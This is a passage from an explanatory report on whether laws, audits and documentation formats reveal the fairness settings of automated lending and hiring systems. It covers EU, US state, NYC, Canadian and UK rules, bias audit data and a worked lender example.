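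A company that builds another firm's system into its own product would have to pass on the original developer's documents. This would help an employer whose hiring tool runs on someone else's model, though the tool's maker can only pass on what the original developer wrote.

The attorney general revised the rules in October and held a hearing on the 26th. Business groups objected to the short time left to comply and to possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC, a privacy group, testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm. The revised draft kept the January start date, but the attorney general promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, so a vendor that merely says too little about its fairness settings is unlikely to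 be an early target.

### What can a refused applicant find out?

An applicant has no right to see the technical file the EU requires or a Colorado vendor's documents. But several laws let people ask about decisions that affected them, and the answers may reveal part of a fairness choice.

In the EU, the most important of these laws is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to the customer's data.

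The explanation has to be intelligible, so sending the applicant a complex formula doesn't satisfy the duty. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy has to hand the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

Whether a disclosure law covers a fairness parameter depends on how the lender applies the parameter. Suppose a lender refuses a low-scoring applicant in group A under its parity rule, but would have given her a 50% chance of approval if she had belonged to group B. The lender used her group membership to reach its decision, so an honest account of the procedure should mention it.

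If the lender had instead applied a penalty during training and left group membership out of the finished model, changing her group data would not have changed her result. The lender could describe how the model used her income and debts without mentioning the penalty. The ruling also concerns how a company reached a particular result, and it doesn't clearly require the company to justify choosing one model over another.

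California's new rules apply from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they entitle consumers to learn the system's purpose, how it processed their information, the output it produced and how the business used that output. The explanation of the processing covers "the parameters and the specific output itself". As in the EU, "parameters" might not include a weight that the developer used only in training. But a consumer's request might well reveal a cut-off, because cut-offs determine how a business uses a score.

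Many decisions fall outside the California rules, which cover only systems that replace human decision-making. A system isn't covered if a person who understands its output analyses that output with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. An employer that reviews its vendor's scores in this way could therefore be exempt. California's privacy law also exempts much of the financial data that federal law already protects, so the lender in the example may have little to disclose under it.

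Businesses covered by the California rules must write a risk assessment that addresses the system's logic, its assumptions and limitations, and possible harms such as discrimination. The state's privacy regulator can demand to see the assessment, but the business doesn't have to publish it. Of everything the rules require, this assessment is the most likely to include a developer's reasons for its fairness parameters.

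Colorado's draft rules would give refused applicants more detail than the act does. The August version required a deployer to give the principal reasons for a decision, to disclose the applicant's score if the decision relied on one, and to identify any fact that led to automatic refusal. One of its examples was a credit score of 580. But a lender that already sends the refusal notice that federal credit law requires would need to add only basic information about the system and the applicant's rights. The extra detail would therefore matter more to tenants and job applicants than to borrowers.

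The draft rules also treat a person's final score or ranking as personal data that the deployer must produce on request, and the October version kept this provision. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates.

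Refused applicants could work out a fairness parameter by comparing their scores, though this would take some coordination. Suppose a landlord uses separate cut-offs for two groups. If the highest score among many refused applicants is 649 in group A and 619 in group B, they could infer cut-offs of about 650 and 620. They would have found the fairness parameter, which is good for accountability, while learning very little about the model that a rival could copy.

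Colorado's act doesn't cover fraud prevention decisions or require disclosures that would weaken fraud controls required by law. That fits the evidence from DWP, where secrecy about detection methods was easier to defend than secrecy about results by group.

### Public bodies in Canada and the UK

Governments can impose stricter duties on their own departments than on private firms. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal departments since 2019, requires them to complete an *algorithmic impact assessment* before they use a system, and to publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels. Departments must also test for unintended bias before launch.

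On the questionnaire, for instance, the department reports whether it has a documented process for testing its data for bias and whether it will publish that information. A reader of the results may therefore learn that a process exists, but not which measure the department used, what it found or what it changed. For systems above the lowest level, the department must also get an expert review and publish at least a plain-language summary of it. The reviewer could discuss the trade-off, but the directive doesn't expressly require this.

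UK government policy, rather than statute, requires central government departments to describe their algorithmic tools in a public register under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The template covers why the department uses the tool, what alternatives it considered, how well the tool performs, and what risks it creates. Departments can record a fairness choice and their reasons for it, but no field specifically requires this. Departments can also withhold information under freedom of information exemptions, as DWP did with 17 fields.

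The Equality Act 2010 also requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect protected groups. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that a police force had breached this duty by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The vendor had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court understood why, but held that the secrecy didn't relieve the police of their duty.

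A public body in Britain therefore has a legal reason to ask vendors about fairness before it buys a system, but it doesn't have to publish their answers. The Act requires it to give proper thought to equality. A written record helps prove that officials did so, but the Act doesn't require one for each system.

### The laws compared

The answers below concern the fairness parameter itself, such as a penalty weight, a group-specific cut-off or a decision to make no adjustment.

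| Law | Must the developer or deployer record the choice? | Must it record the reasons? | Who may read the record? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 for stand-alone systems | Probably, if it made an adjustment; less clearly if it made none | Yes, for key design choices | Authorities. Deployers and the public may see performance by group |
| GDPR, after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling | It must be able to explain the choice if it applied it to the person's own data | Not clearly | The person concerned. A regulator or court decides disputes over trade secrets |
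| Colorado's 2024 act (repealed) | In part, as steps taken against discrimination | Not expressly | Deployers and the attorney general. The public would have seen a general statement |
| Colorado's SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Not at first, but developers must notify deployers of changes with a material effect | No | Deployers and the attorney general. The public sees release notes if the developer publishes them |
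| California's rules, from January 2027 | In part, in a risk assessment | In part, as assumptions behind the system's logic | The privacy regulator. Consumers can ask how the system handled their own data |
| Canada's directive (federal departments) | Not expressly, though departments must test for bias | Not expressly | Anyone can read the impact assessment and, for higher-impact systems, at least a summary of the expert review |
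| UK register and equality duty (public bodies) | Not expressly | In part, as reasons for using the tool | Anyone can read the register, apart from exempt fields |

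## Would a bias audit reveal the choice?

Most legally required records, such as the EU's technical files, are closed to the public, so outsiders often have to rely on bias audits. An *outcome audit* compares the decisions or scores that different groups received. A *design audit* also examines the model, the records of its training, and the candidate models that the developer rejected. Upstart's monitor had roughly the access needed for a design audit. New York City only requires employers to publish outcome figures, which don't identify a fairness parameter.

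### Two routes to a ratio of 0.80

The lender in the worked example can raise its impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.80 by approving 40 low scorers from group B or by refusing 50 medium scorers from group A. Each medium scorer has a 70% chance of repaying, so each refusal reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 0.4.

| | Approve 40 low scorers from B | Refuse 50 medium scorers from A |
| --- | --- | --- |
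| Approved in A | 800 | 750 |
| Approved in B | 640 | 600 |
| Impact ratio | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correct decisions | 74.6% | 74.0% |
| Whose result changes | 40 people in B get loans, and about 24 of them default | 50 people in A lose loans, and about 35 of them would have repaid |

Someone who sees only the ratio can't tell whether group B gained 40 loans or group A lost 50. Even if accuracy is published too, they can't tell the lottery among low scorers from the refusals. Both give the same ratio and accuracy, but the lottery adds 100 loans and the refusals remove 50.

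The approval rates for each group would distinguish these three rules, but a reader still wouldn't know what the rates were before any adjustment. Suppose another lender's group B has 340 medium scorers and 360 low scorers. If that lender approves everyone with a high or medium score and makes no adjustment, it will report approval rates of 80% and 64%, the same rates the first lender reports after approving 40 low scorers.

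### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor who has each applicant's score and loan decision can detect separate cut-offs. If no low scorers in group A get loans but some in group B do, the lender is treating the groups differently.

A penalty applied during training is harder to find. Under the hiring formula that HireVue's staff published, the finished model contains a coefficient for each input but not β, the weight on group differences. An auditor would need the training records to learn β, and the rejected models to see how other values of β would have performed.

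Developers can give auditors considerable access without handing over their code. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues suggest in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that future laws could let auditors run any test they like through an interface that hides the model's internal values. Such tests would show how the model behaves, but the auditor would still have to ask for the training records.

### New York City's Local Law 144

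New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either.

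The employer has to publish a summary that gives:

- the number of applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two;
- the share of each category that the tool selected or, if the tool gives scores, the share that scored above the median;
- each category's impact ratio;
- the number of people whose category is unknown;
- the source of the data, the date of the audit, and the date the employer began using the tool.

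The law makes the employer, not the vendor, responsible for the audit, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The vendor may still arrange an audit itself. The duty therefore falls on a company that may not know which fairness parameters its vendor set. Under the same guidance, employers don't have to act on the results, although discrimination law still applies to them.

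Employers don't have to publish the tool's accuracy, any fairness adjustment or any alternatives the vendor rejected, and the audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal employment regulator, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question under civil rights law is whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. The ratios don't show this either. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to access the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

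For tools that give scores, the required measure can fail to reflect a fairness adjustment at all. Suppose an employer's tool gives 2,000 job applicants the same scores as the lender's applicants. The median is a medium score, so only high scorers are above it. They make up 50% of group A and 30% of group B, so the ratio is 0.60. The employer would publish 0.60 whether it advanced only high and medium scorers, added 40 low scorers from group B, or selected both groups at equal rates, because the calculation doesn't use the employer's cut-offs.

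Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) raise a broader objection in *Local Law 144*, showing that an audit can understate bias if it compares only the share of each group that scores above the median. That comparison ignores how the groups differ across the rest of the scores. The researchers worked for Holistic AI, which conducts these audits.

Auditors may also leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The city's rules include a worked example with 2,571 applicants of known sex and race. The only ratio below 0.80 is the 0.789 for Native American or Alaska Native women, 7 of whom were selected out of 17. An auditor could omit that ratio because these women are 0.7% of the applicants. The exemption has a statistical reason, since in a group this small, one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

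### What employers have published

Few audits appeared at first. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. In another early search, Wright and colleagues found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The low numbers don't prove that employers broke the law, because they decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight can conclude that it needs no audit. Outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

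Gerchick and colleagues made the largest collection of audits. They spent hundreds of hours searching for those published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports from 31 organisations. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit. The city kept no central list, as far as the researchers knew, and some employers or auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

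They found that 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.80. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.80. These results are compatible because each report contains many ratios. Wright and colleagues counted 386 ratios in 13 reports, or about 30 per report, so if 4% are low, the average report has just over one low ratio.

The quality of the data varied widely. About 75% of the reports used records of real applicants, and 16% used test data, which the rules allow when an employer has too few records. The researchers could not identify the source for the rest. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and an audit like that can't reveal a fairness adjustment or anything else about how the tool treats people.

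Employers may also pool their records, even if they hire for different jobs. The audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include some of the same results. A reader can't tell how much of a pooled ratio comes from the employer that posted it. Two employers could set very different cut-offs on the same tool and publish identical figures.

Comparisons over time are difficult too. If the ratios rose between the 2023 and 2024 audits, the vendor might have strengthened its fairness penalty, or different people might have applied. The researchers found a matching 2024 audit for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Without version numbers, they often could not tell whether the tool had changed.

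### How much missing data can change a ratio

In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. If *x* applicants are of unknown race, the true selection rate for a group must lie between these limits:

known selected ÷ (known applicants + *x*) and (known selected + *x*) ÷ (known applicants + *x*)

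These limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower limit also assumes that the tool selected none of them, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all.

In the city's worked example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.84 compared with white applicants. The sex or race of another 250 applicants is unknown. If all of them were Black, which is unlikely, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. If they had the same racial mix as the other applicants, about 38 would be Black, and the ratio would be between 0.77 and 0.94. It could therefore still be above or below 0.80.

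In the real audits, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.80 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one. Upstart's monitor estimated applicants' race, but the city doesn't let auditors do this to fill in missing data. Auditors could still report the selection rate for people of unknown race, which would narrow the range. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require this.

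### Enforcement before and after 2026

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The Comptroller checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls about automated hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the right department.

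The law allows fines of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote their 2025 paper.

The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to handle complaints better and, where appropriate, to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. A demonstration could reveal more than the published ratios because an inspector could ask whether the software lets employers adjust results by group.

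In 2026 Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the FTC, became commissioner of the enforcing department. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department also gained a larger budget, more staff and a research division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. The city also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

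In July 2026, the city's rules page still listed the audit rules that took effect three years earlier. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits with fewer errors, but the audits will still omit fairness parameters unless the city changes what employers must publish.

Employers in New York may face the question of whether a less discriminatory practice could have met their business need. This matters under an amendment to the state's human rights law, described in JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. These audits don't address that question, since a ratio of 0.75 doesn't show whether a better model was available.

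### Searching for a fairer model from outside

A claimant could show that a less discriminatory alternative exists by building one, but this may require more data and computing power than the claimant can get. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating the trade-off curve instead. If the developer's model is far from the curve, a less discriminatory alternative should exist, even though nobody has built it.

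The claimant needs four things:

1. test data for measuring models' performance and the gap between groups;
2. a small sample of the developer's training data;
3. an estimate of the model's size, meaning how many internal values the developer's software learned from the data;
4. an estimate of how many records the developer used to train it.

Both sides will normally have used test data earlier in the lawsuit. The developer has to supply the other three.

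The method measures performance by *cross-entropy loss*, which penalises wrong predictions more heavily the more confident the model was. It measures fairness by the difference between the two groups' average predicted scores. The claimant trains small models on the sample, giving each a different penalty weight for the group gap. The best results form a trade-off curve for small models. The claimant then fits this formula to the curve:

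lowest loss at gap Δ = C + k/Nᵖ + k/Dʳ + h(Δ)

Here N is the model's size, D is the number of training records, and h gives the shape of the curve. Researchers call this kind of formula a *scaling law* because it predicts how results change as models and datasets grow. In this formula, a larger model or more data lowers every point on the curve by the same amount, so the shape stays the same. The claimant can therefore learn the shape from small models, which take little compute to train, and then put the developer's values of N and D into the formula.

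Suppose k is 10 and p is 0.5. The size term is 0.10 for a small model with 10,000 learned values and 0.01 for a large one with a million, so the large model's curve is 0.09 lower. Having more data would lower it further, but this example leaves that out. If the small models reach a loss of 0.55 at a group gap of 0.10, a large model should reach 0.46 at the same gap. A developer whose large model has a loss of 0.48 and a gap of 0.20 could have halved the gap and made better predictions.

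### How reliable is the estimate?

The formula has seven unknown constants, three of them in h, so Cen and colleagues say that a claimant could fit it with as few as seven small models. But solving for the seven constants would use all seven results, leaving none to check the fit.

Their own experiments used many more models. They created 10,000 artificial records with 20 features each and trained models with 100 penalty weights, three times per weight. They varied the size of the models but not the amount of data. The formula matched the resulting curves well but not perfectly, even though the records broke one of its assumptions, that group membership is unrelated to people's other features.

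However, many different sets of constants fitted the same curve, and the choice among them matters when a claimant extrapolates to a much larger model. Researchers often set p at 0.5, but Cen and colleagues report one fit that uses 0.7. If the developer's model is 100 times larger than the claimant's, the size term shrinks to a tenth of its value with p at 0.5 and to about a twenty-fifth with p at 0.7. A claimant who picked the wrong p could misjudge how much better the developer might have done.

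Cen and colleagues describe the method as conservative, because a claimant will rarely find the best small models and so will tend to underestimate what is possible. That is true of the small models' curve, but an extrapolation can also overestimate what is possible and imply an alternative that doesn't exist. The method still needs a test on real lending or hiring data. The researchers don't know whether courts would accept its results as proof, but they suggest that claimants could at least use them to justify requesting more access.

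### Does the search make disclosure unnecessary?

The search requires some disclosure, though much less than a full technical file. A developer could block it by refusing to provide a data sample. A court can order the developer to cooperate, but a journalist or a rejected applicant who hasn't sued can't.

The method also searches only the data the developer already uses. The lender's second model uses bank-account records, so a claimant with a sample of the first model's training data would never find the second model.

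Under Cen and colleagues' definition, a model can use group membership as an input, so some of the alternatives the method finds may be unlawful. A claimant could avoid this by training only models without that input.

Even a successful search doesn't reveal the developer's choice, because the claimant tries a range of penalty weights without learning which one the developer used. If the lender's unadjusted rule lay on the curve, the claimant would know that greater equality required a trade-off, but not whether the lender had considered a ratio of 0.80 and rejected it or had never looked for alternatives.

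If a developer published the models it rejected, claimants would have much less of this work to do, but they would have to trust that the developer had searched properly. Cen and colleagues argue that claimants should be able to check for themselves even if the law required developers to search.

### What audits and self-disclosure can each establish

An audit can test whether a developer's statement is true. Suppose the lender announces that it reached a ratio of 0.80 by approving 40 low scorers from group B. An auditor with the scores and decisions can count those approvals. If the lender had instead refused 50 medium scorers from group A, the auditor would find those refusals. Auditors can also look for disparities that the developer never tested for, and they can choose the data themselves, so the developer can't pick the dataset that gives the best ratio.

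These advantages depend on the auditor's rigour. Gerchick and colleagues found that one firm declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

Only the developer can explain what it was trying to achieve. An auditor who counts the 40 extra approvals can't tell whether the lender was trying to meet the four-fifths rule, had set a limit on lost accuracy, or wanted more customers in group B. Training records may not show the reason either, unless someone wrote it down.

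Once the developer states its reasons, an auditor can check them against the records. If the lender says it stopped at 40 approvals because it would give up no more than half a percentage point of accuracy, the auditor can calculate that this limit would have allowed 50, and ask why the lender didn't make the other ten.

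## How could the choice be published, and what should the record say?

Auditors can check a developer's reasons only if the developer has written them down. Few of the standard formats for describing AI systems have a specific place for a fairness parameter. A developer can often complete every field and still leave out the value it chose, the options it rejected and its reasons.

### What the existing formats cover

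*Model cards*, introduced in 2019, are short documents that describe a trained model's intended use, performance and limitations. IBM's *factsheets*, from the same year, are modelled on the declarations manufacturers issue to certify that a product meets a standard. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, point out that model cards only recommend giving results for separate groups, and that factsheets treat fairness as one broad risk among others. A hiring vendor could complete either without mentioning β, the weight it put on group differences.

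*System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) proposed a scorecard for audits of decision systems, called a *system card*. (AI companies use the same name for the reports they publish with new chatbots.) The auditor grades the system on 56 criteria, including whether the developer has justified its choice of model and whether its records trace each design decision to the people responsible. But the card shows only the grades, as coloured arcs from red to green. A green arc for model selection would mean that the auditor found the lender's justification adequate, but it would not show what the justification was.

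*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, with templates for the EU's technical file. Developers record what they did about bias before, during and after training, then finish with a "Fairness Impact Statement" on the trade-offs they made. The lender would report there that it gave up 0.4 points of accuracy, though the template doesn't expressly require it to list the options it rejected.

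For generative models, such as chatbots, Vladimirova and colleagues propose *Fairness Cards*. A card has eight mandatory fields: the system, its intended use, the harms in question, the groups compared, the test procedure, the measures and pass marks, the mitigations and trade-offs, and the plan for monitoring. Developers must justify their pass marks or register them in advance. Under mitigations and trade-offs, they describe what they did to reduce bias, what new problems this might cause, and how they measured the trade-offs. That field doesn't explicitly cover the strength of an adjustment or the alternatives, and the two example cards that accompany the proposal omit the field.

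Vladimirova and colleagues say that the cards don't directly address decisions about jobs, credit or services. Their main experiment is still relevant to the lender because it shows how much a result can depend on the test. They had one language model write about men and women of two religions, and counted the responses that contained words from a list of stereotypes. For the worst-affected group, the rate was 23% when the model continued a story and 4% when it wrote a personnel memo, so if the limit were 5%, the model would pass only the memo test.

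A published trade-off curve shows the rejected options, and it shows the chosen one if the developer marks it. OPTN's dashboard for lung transplants worked much this way. But a curve doesn't show why the developer chose one option over the others, and it can't include options the developer never tried.

A change log lists each change with its date. Lucaj and colleagues treat every version of a document as permanent, so developers add a new version instead of overwriting the old one. Readers of Amsterdam's register entry could have learned from such a log that the pilot had contradicted the entry. The log shows the original fairness parameter only if developers include it in the log's first entry.

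None of these formats ensures that the people affected have any say. In *Fairness*, Curto and Comim (2023) propose a process in which the developer first agrees on fairness objectives with representatives of those people, who may also conclude that nobody should build the system. The developer then publishes the trade-offs. Curto and Comim have not tested the process in practice. They also require equal approval rates as a minimum, so the lender's applicants could not choose a ratio of 0.80 even if they all preferred it.

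| Format | Value chosen | Options rejected | Reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model card or IBM factsheet | Not expressly | No | Not expressly |
| System card | No, only grades | No | Graded but not shown |
| TechOps template | In part, as mitigation and trade-offs | Not expressly | In part |
| Fairness Card | In part, as mitigation | Not expressly | For pass marks |
| Trade-off curve | If the developer marks it | Yes | No |
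| Change log | If the entry gives it | No | If the entry gives them |
| Algorithm register | Rarely | Sometimes, as alternatives to the whole tool | Sometimes, for using the tool |

### How complete are public registers?

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) examined 8,368 records of government AI systems in 72 countries and sorted the registers' fields into 23 kinds of information. Every register named the system and the body responsible for it, but only two had a field for risks, only two had one for external evaluation, and only the US inventory had one for appeals. None of the 23 kinds was a fairness measure or setting, though an agency could mention these under risks or evaluation.

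Agencies don't always fill in the fields a register provides. The US inventory covered 21 of the 23 kinds of information, but its fields were on average only 55% complete. Argentina's and Singapore's registers were fully complete but covered only five and eight kinds, respectively.

Das and Guha distinguish a field left blank from one the register never had. If a register has no field for fairness parameters, a reader can't tell whether a department made an adjustment or even considered one. A blank field at least shows that the department didn't answer, so a journalist or an MP knows what to ask.

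The closest existing field is in a standard from Eurocities, a network of European cities. According to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026), the field covers whether the data contain biases and how the city compensates for them. A city that reweighted its training data, as Amsterdam did, could say so there. But the field is optional, and cities can write whatever they like in it.

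Many systems never reach a register. Peljto and colleagues cite research by Nieuwenhuizen, who found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. Registers can also list mostly uncontroversial systems. Das and Ahmed (2026) report in *Bureaucratic Silences* that 86% of the 409 systems in Canada's first federal register were for internal use. They warn that such registers may offer "visibility without contestability".

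Nieuwenhuizen also found that filling in the entries made officials consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks. This gives some support to the argument that disclosure makes developers choose more carefully. However, the benefit came from completing the form, so a form that officials showed only to a regulator might have had the same effect.

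### Do vendors inform or advertise?

Vendors who describe their own products have a reason to make them look good. Some of the best evidence on how they handle this incentive comes from the GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 public bodies, mainly US state and local governments. The coalition publishes a searchable list of vendors' completed AI FactSheets, a form with 23 open-ended questions. Governments don't generally require the form by law, but vendors must complete it to join the coalition.

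In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied 39 completed FactSheets. Two researchers independently scored how much each one disclosed, on a scale from one to three, then settled their disagreements. The team also interviewed nine people who worked for vendors and ten who worked for public agencies.

Buyers could learn most about a product's purpose, on which 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score, and much less about how vendors had built and tested it. On training data, 22 FactSheets got the lowest score, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Another ten gave the type of data but rarely how the vendor had obtained it or which populations it represented.

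Twenty-one FactSheets gave no performance results. Of these, 18 mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without a figure. Other FactSheets gave a figure but not the data behind it, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so buyers could not easily compare products.

The interviews suggest several reasons. Vendors saw the coalition's list as a marketplace, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. They also feared that anything they told an agency would reach competitors through freedom of information requests. One said of its methods, "that's our edge". Some vendors didn't have the answers, because they had built their products on another company's model. A duty to publish would not solve this last problem unless it also covered the company that built the model.

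Vendors therefore used the FactSheets both to inform and to advertise. They were clearest where information might help sell the product and vaguest where it might help a rival or expose a weakness. They would probably be vague about fairness parameters too, because disclosing them may mean admitting a loss of accuracy if they adjusted the model, or a disparity if they did not.

The study doesn't test this directly, because the researchers did not score fairness parameters. Many of the products were tools such as chatbots for residents, not decision systems. The researchers also didn't compare these vendors with any who answered in private or under a legal duty, so the study can't show how much of the vagueness arose because the answers were public.

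Vendors may leave out results partly because of how the form is written. They can answer an open-ended question about performance by naming a measure, but a box marked "impact ratio" requires a number. New York City's audit rules specify the calculation, and the published audits do contain ratios, though they may have other faults. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest studying whether such specific requirements lead to better disclosure.

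They advise agencies to treat a FactSheet as a starting point and to follow it with questions, trials and independent audits. One agency employee recalled that a vendor had answered openly because it knew the questions weren't "a 'gotcha'". This suggests that a buyer can sometimes learn privately what the vendor would not publish.

### Who needs to see what?

Different readers need different amounts of detail. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of algorithm registers, cites research warning that disclosure can fail if it is too technical. Peljto and colleagues suggest layers, with a simple register entry for most people and a link to a model card for specialists. A vendor of credit scores could divide its information like this:

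| Information | Public | Deployers | Regulators and auditors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness measure, target and results by group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Options considered, their costs and the reasons for the choice | Summary | Yes | Yes |
| Formula, penalty weight and how to change it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inputs and how the score uses them | General description | What they need to run the system | Yes |
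| Rejected models, training records and individual decisions | No | Their own decisions | Yes |

The public would see enough to object to a ratio of 0.80, but little that an applicant could exploit. Deployers need the settings because they may change them and can be liable for the results. Regulators and auditors need the remaining material to check whether what the public and deployers were told is true.

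Each kind of access has a weakness. The public can't verify what it reads. A deployer that likes its vendor's scores has little reason to look for problems or report them. A regulator may never open the file. These groups also aren't always separate. If the deployer is a public agency, freedom of information law may let anyone request what the vendor sent it. If a bank builds its own model, the developer and the deployer are the same company, so a regulator or auditor would be the only outsider who can see more than the public.

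Some exceptions are reasonable even for public bodies. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets them withhold information if publishing it would prejudice law enforcement, harm someone's commercial interests or help people game a system. NL Digital Government reports that the Dutch competition and consumer regulator describes some of its algorithms only in broad terms to protect its investigations. But readers may not notice that a vague description leaves something out. Stating in the entry what the agency has withheld, and why, would avoid this.

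### Sealed records and cryptographic proofs

If a lender keeps its fairness parameter confidential until someone sues, people may suspect that it invented its reasons afterwards. A cryptographic *commitment*, which works like a sealed and dated envelope, can help with this:

1. The lender writes its record and adds a long random number.
2. Software turns the file into a short code. Changing a single character of the file would produce a different code.
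3. The lender publishes the code in a dated list that another organisation keeps.
4. If a court or regulator later asks for the record, the lender hands over the file. Anyone with the file can recalculate the code and check that it matches.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works because the code reveals nothing about the file and the lender can't feasibly find a different file that produces the same code. λ is easy to guess, so without the random number, a rival that knew the record's wording could try 0.01, 0.02 and so on until the code matched.

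A matching code proves that the lender had written the record by that date, but not that the lender followed the rule. The lender could also have sealed ten different records and opened the one that suited it. To prevent this, the list could accept only one record for each version of the model.

The lender can use a *zero-knowledge proof* to show that it applied a rule. This kind of proof shows that a statement about hidden information is true without revealing anything else about that information. The lender would seal its model and then prove to an auditor that the sealed model gives an impact ratio of at least 0.80 on a set of test applications. It could also prove to each applicant that the sealed model produced her result. Loi and colleagues want developers to prove that they apply the same rule to everyone, and these proofs would let the lender do so without publishing the model.

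Such proofs require a lot of computation, but they are practical for at least some models. *FairZK* (2025) describes software that generated a proof of fairness in 343 seconds for a model with 47 million internal values.

Luck and colleagues stress that a proof about a fixed set of test cases doesn't show how the model will treat new applicants. Auditors can reduce this problem by using data the developer has never seen. A proof also can't show that the recorded outcomes are unbiased, that loan officers follow the model, or that 0.80 is a fair target. A lender could produce an equally valid proof whether it reached 0.80 by refusing 50 medium scorers from group A or by approving 40 low scorers from group B.

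### A one-page record for the lender

The record below covers the lender's decision to approve 40 low scorers from group B. The example is set in a country where the law permits this preference, since in the United States the record could be evidence of disparate treatment. The administrative details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| System | Consumer loan score, version 3 |
| Predicted outcome | Whether the applicant repays the loan in full |
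| Main rule | Approve everyone more likely than not to repay. This assumes that a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns. |
| Groups | A and B, from applicants' own answers; 1,000 applicants in each. No tests yet for other groups. |
| Fairness measure | Impact ratio, with a minimum of 0.80 |
| Option chosen | Approve 40 of group B's 400 low scorers, by lottery |
| Result | The ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.80. Among people who would repay, the lender refuses 10.8% in group A (no change) and 22.5% in group B (previously 25.0%). |
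| Cost | 8 fewer correct decisions in 2,000, with a standard error of about 7. The repayment estimate comes from a trial of 100 loans to low scorers. |
| Who gains | About 16 people in group B who get a loan and repay it |
| Who loses | About 24 people in group B who get a loan and default, and the lender, which bears the losses on those loans. Group A's 200 low scorers are equally likely to repay but cannot enter the lottery. |
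| Who decided | The lending committee, by four votes to one. The modelling team had recommended no adjustment. |
| Reasons | The committee considered 0.75 too unequal and took 0.80 from a rule of thumb in US employment law. It went no further because most of the extra borrowers are likely to default. |
| Date | 1 December 2026. Replaces version 2, which had no adjustment. |
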